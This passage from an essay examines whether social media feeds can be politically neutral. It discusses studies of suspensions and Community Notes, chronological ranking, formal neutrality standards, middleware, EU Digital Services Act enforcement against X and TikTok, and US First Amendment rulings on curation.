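Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 American election may be a real case of this. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. The study covered 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

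The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so a policy against misinformation would probably have affected that group more, even if it was applied without regard to politics.

Someone has to decide what counts as low quality, though, an objection the magazine Reason anticipated when it covered the study. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness, and if they leaned left, they might have marked down right-wing sites. To test this, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the gap was again about fourfold. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

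This answers much, but not all, of the objection. The 60 sites came from lists already labelled mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news, so somebody had judged them before either group rated them. A site's reputation is also a poor guide to any one article.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead, using X's Community Notes, which appear only if users who usually disagree agree that they are helpful. Of 218,382 notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Users rated 10.4% of those notes helpful, compared with 6.8% of notes on Democrats' posts. As a result, X's users flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, even though Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample.

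That sample counted posts rather than views. X's ranked feed favoured conservative posts in 2023, so more people may have had the chance to object to them. The extra exposure could explain some of the additional notes, but it doesn't easily explain why people on both sides were more likely to find those notes helpful.

Neither study shows that conservatives in general spread more misinformation, because people who post about politics on X are unusual. The studies also don't rule out bias by the platforms. Mosleh and his colleagues make the narrower point that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias in either direction. To find bias, researchers would have to compare how a platform treats people who behave alike.

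### Is newest first neutral?

A chronological feed avoids arguments about accuracy because it orders posts only by time. Its rule is short, any user can check it, and the owner can't secretly bias it against a political party.

The results still depend on who posts most. Suppose a reader in the same invented country follows 30 Red accounts and 30 Blue ones. Each Red account posts twice a day and each Blue one three times, so 60 of the day's 150 posts are Red, and the ten newest will on average include four Red and six Blue. If the Blue accounts doubled their output, Red's share would drop from 40% to 25%, even if the quality of the posts stayed the same. Timing also matters, because posts published just before people wake up will be near the top of their morning feeds.

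The accounts a reader follows are not a neutral starting point either, because a ranked feed may already have influenced whom they follow, as the X experiment suggested. Chronological order protects well against secret manipulation by the platform but poorly against other sources of bias.

### How close can a feed get?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can avoid taking a position, because moderate views are political too and doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It still proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The paper is about chatbots, but several of the methods would also work for feeds.

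One is "uniform neutrality", which they write as:

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

Here M is the system, x is a request, and K and L are two sets of information about the person making it. Two readers who ask for today's main political news should get nearly the same stories, whatever the system knows about them. "Reflective neutrality" instead gives each reader a system that shares their leanings. "Reasonable pluralism" presents every reasonable view, so someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak claims may look as credible as strong ones.

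A feed can't be both uniform and reflective, so calling it "approximately neutral" means little unless people agree on which standard of neutrality it should approximate.

The example of Red and Blue suggests that we can use approximation to rule out extreme feeds, but not to choose among the rest. The baselines in that example produced feeds with three, four, five, six and seven Red stories. A feed with nine is further from all of these than a feed with seven, so supporters of every baseline could agree that it's worse. Between three and seven, though, moving closer to one baseline means moving away from another.

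Fisher and colleagues also suggest a "political nutrition label" listing a system's leanings and their likely sources. This would help readers choose, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a model can sway people even when they know it is biased.

### Designers, readers or editors?

Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, thinks designers should build diversity into news recommenders. Her 2019 article *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* links different kinds of diversity to different ideas of democracy. A liberal recommender helps readers pursue their own interests, a participatory one gives them what they need to take part in public life, and a deliberative one brings opposing arguments together.

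This makes designers state their values, but it also lets them decide what is good for other people. Readers may not welcome those decisions, as Stray and colleagues found when they added reliable news to people's feeds.

Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2020 that readers should decide, so that no single company would choose for everyone. Readers would use "middleware", software from independent companies that ranks or filters a platform's posts. One company might favour local news and another might remove insults. Bluesky already works partly this way.

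Most people might never choose a feed, just as most participants in the X experiment stayed with the default. Those who did choose might pick a feed that favored their own side. Competing feeds could also be less varied than they look. If most of them relied on the same few language models, they might rank the same outlets highly.

Others would let one person or company keep choosing, but make them answer publicly for their choices. A feed's owner could publish its selection rules and any instructions it gives to a model, announce changes, and reply to complaints, as ombudsmen do at some newspapers. A platform that assembles billions of feeds a day can answer only for its rules, because it can't explain each feed the way an editor can explain a front page of 20 stories.

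When editors must answer for their choices, officials can also pressure them, as the FTC did with its complaint about Apple News. If officials can punish a company, its editors may start picking stories that officials like, which would be a new bias.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't require feeds to be politically balanced and sets no baseline. Its main duties concern explanation, choice and access:

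- Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways for users to change them.
- Article 38 requires "very large" services, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict what someone is like or wants.
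- Article 40 requires them to give vetted researchers non-public data for studying risks to society.

Very large services must also assess and reduce such risks, including risks to elections and public health.

The duty to explain doesn't require platforms to list every parameter or publish its weight, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. A platform could therefore tell users that it considers how likely they are to reply, without revealing whether a reply has a weight of 5 or 20. In the earlier example using X's formula, that difference moved the argument from last place to first. Researchers may be able to see more than users can. Bekavac and Mayer point out that although the DSA does not mention source code, nothing in its article on researchers' access excludes it.

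A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological. It could show everyone the most popular posts, with all the problems of popularity ranking. The platform can also keep its profiled feed as the default. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, objected that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they switched it off. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect that choice for users in the Netherlands.

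The law fits AI assistants less well. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines and Reddit to its list of very large platforms. Very large search engines must offer an option without profiling, but according to Freshfields, they don't have to set out the main parameters in their terms. An assistant that picks a reader's news sources may therefore have to disclose less than a social feed does.

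### Enforcement so far

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate record of advertisements and barriers to research. None of these violations concerned ranking. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X's terms banned even the independent collection of public posts. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers better access and allowed six months to carry it out, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X is still appealing the fine.

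In January 2026, the Commission extended a 2023 investigation of X to examine the company's switch to a recommender based on Grok (PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). It also opened a separate case over sexualised images that people had made with the Grok chatbot. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. If companies can decide which parts of their service to examine, the reports are of limited use. The Commission had not decided the Grok case by early December.

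On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's For You feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition. They obtained internal documents, but said they had not needed the exact algorithm. In their view, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

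TikTok can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual global revenue. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. A law proposed in September, the KIDS Act, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone.

With this remedy, the Commission has in effect chosen the user's considered wishes as the baseline. Research on impulsive clicking supports that choice, but the remedy will do little for people who never state their wishes. The remedy also concerns health, where regulators can point to an injury. The Commission issued similar preliminary findings about addictive design at TikTok in February and at Facebook and Instagram in July. None of these cases concerns whether a feed leans left or right.

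American officials nevertheless treat the DSA as a threat to free speech. President Trump called the fine on X censorship, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

### The right to curate in America

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a government can do about a feed's politics. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law banned them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued both states.

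The Supreme Court ruled on the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. It sent both back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere with that "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring equal space for Red and Blue would therefore probably fail.

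The ruling protects moderation decisions as speech, as Fisher and colleagues note, but only for feeds governed by content rules, such as Facebook's. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wondered whether the protection would be as strong if a company left the decisions to an AI model.

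In August 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother proceed with part of her lawsuit against TikTok. Her ten-year-old daughter had died imitating a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, the company can't also claim immunity under Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts. Platforms' freedom to curate may therefore come with more responsibility for the results.

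In September 2025 another appeals court, in San Francisco, let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalised feeds for children. NetChoice had not shown that such feeds were generally expressive, and the judges thought that whether a feed was expressive could depend on how its algorithm worked. A feed that only predicts clicks may therefore have weaker free-speech protection than one in which a language model follows the feed owner's written standards. If other courts agree, American governments will find it hardest to regulate the feeds that most openly promote their owners' opinions.
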